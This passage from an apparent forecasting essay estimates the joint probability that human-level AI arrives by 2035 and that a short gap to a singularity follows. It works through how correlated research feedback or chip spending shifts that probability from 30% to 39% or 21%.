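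However, a singularity in 2045 would only match Kurzweil's date. A singularity would come by 2040 if arrival by 2035 were followed by a gap of under five years. With probabilities of 50% and 45%, the chance is at least 22.5%. Most forecasts of the gap end at superintelligence, so these figures also assume that the singularity follows promptly. If slow experiments or factories delay technological progress for several more years, the gap will be longer than those forecasts suggest.

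The second probability has to be the chance of a short gap *if human-level AI arrives early*, which may differ from the overall chance of a short gap. Chan and colleagues think AI may automate AI research before most other work. In that case, strong feedback would bring human-level AI sooner and then shorten the gap, as it does in Burtsev's simulations.

To see how much this matters, suppose that feedback is equally likely to be strong or weak. If it is strong, human-level AI has an 80% chance of arriving by 2035 and the gap has a 90% chance of being under ten years. If it is weak, the chances are 20% and 30%. On average they are still 50% and 60%, but the chance of both is

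½ × (80% × 90%) + ½ × (20% × 30%) = 39%

instead of 30%.

The correlation could also run the other way, with early arrival making a short gap less likely. Human-level AI might arrive early because companies spent enormous sums on chips, and that spending could not keep growing fast enough to sustain progress for much longer. If a few difficult tasks delay human-level AI, the gap that follows could be very short. If we paired early arrival with the lower chance of a short gap in the same example, and late arrival with the higher one, the chance of both early arrival and a short gap would fall to 21%. Metaculus and AI Impacts could help settle this by asking the same people how long the gap would be if human-level AI arrived by 2030 and if it arrived after 2040.
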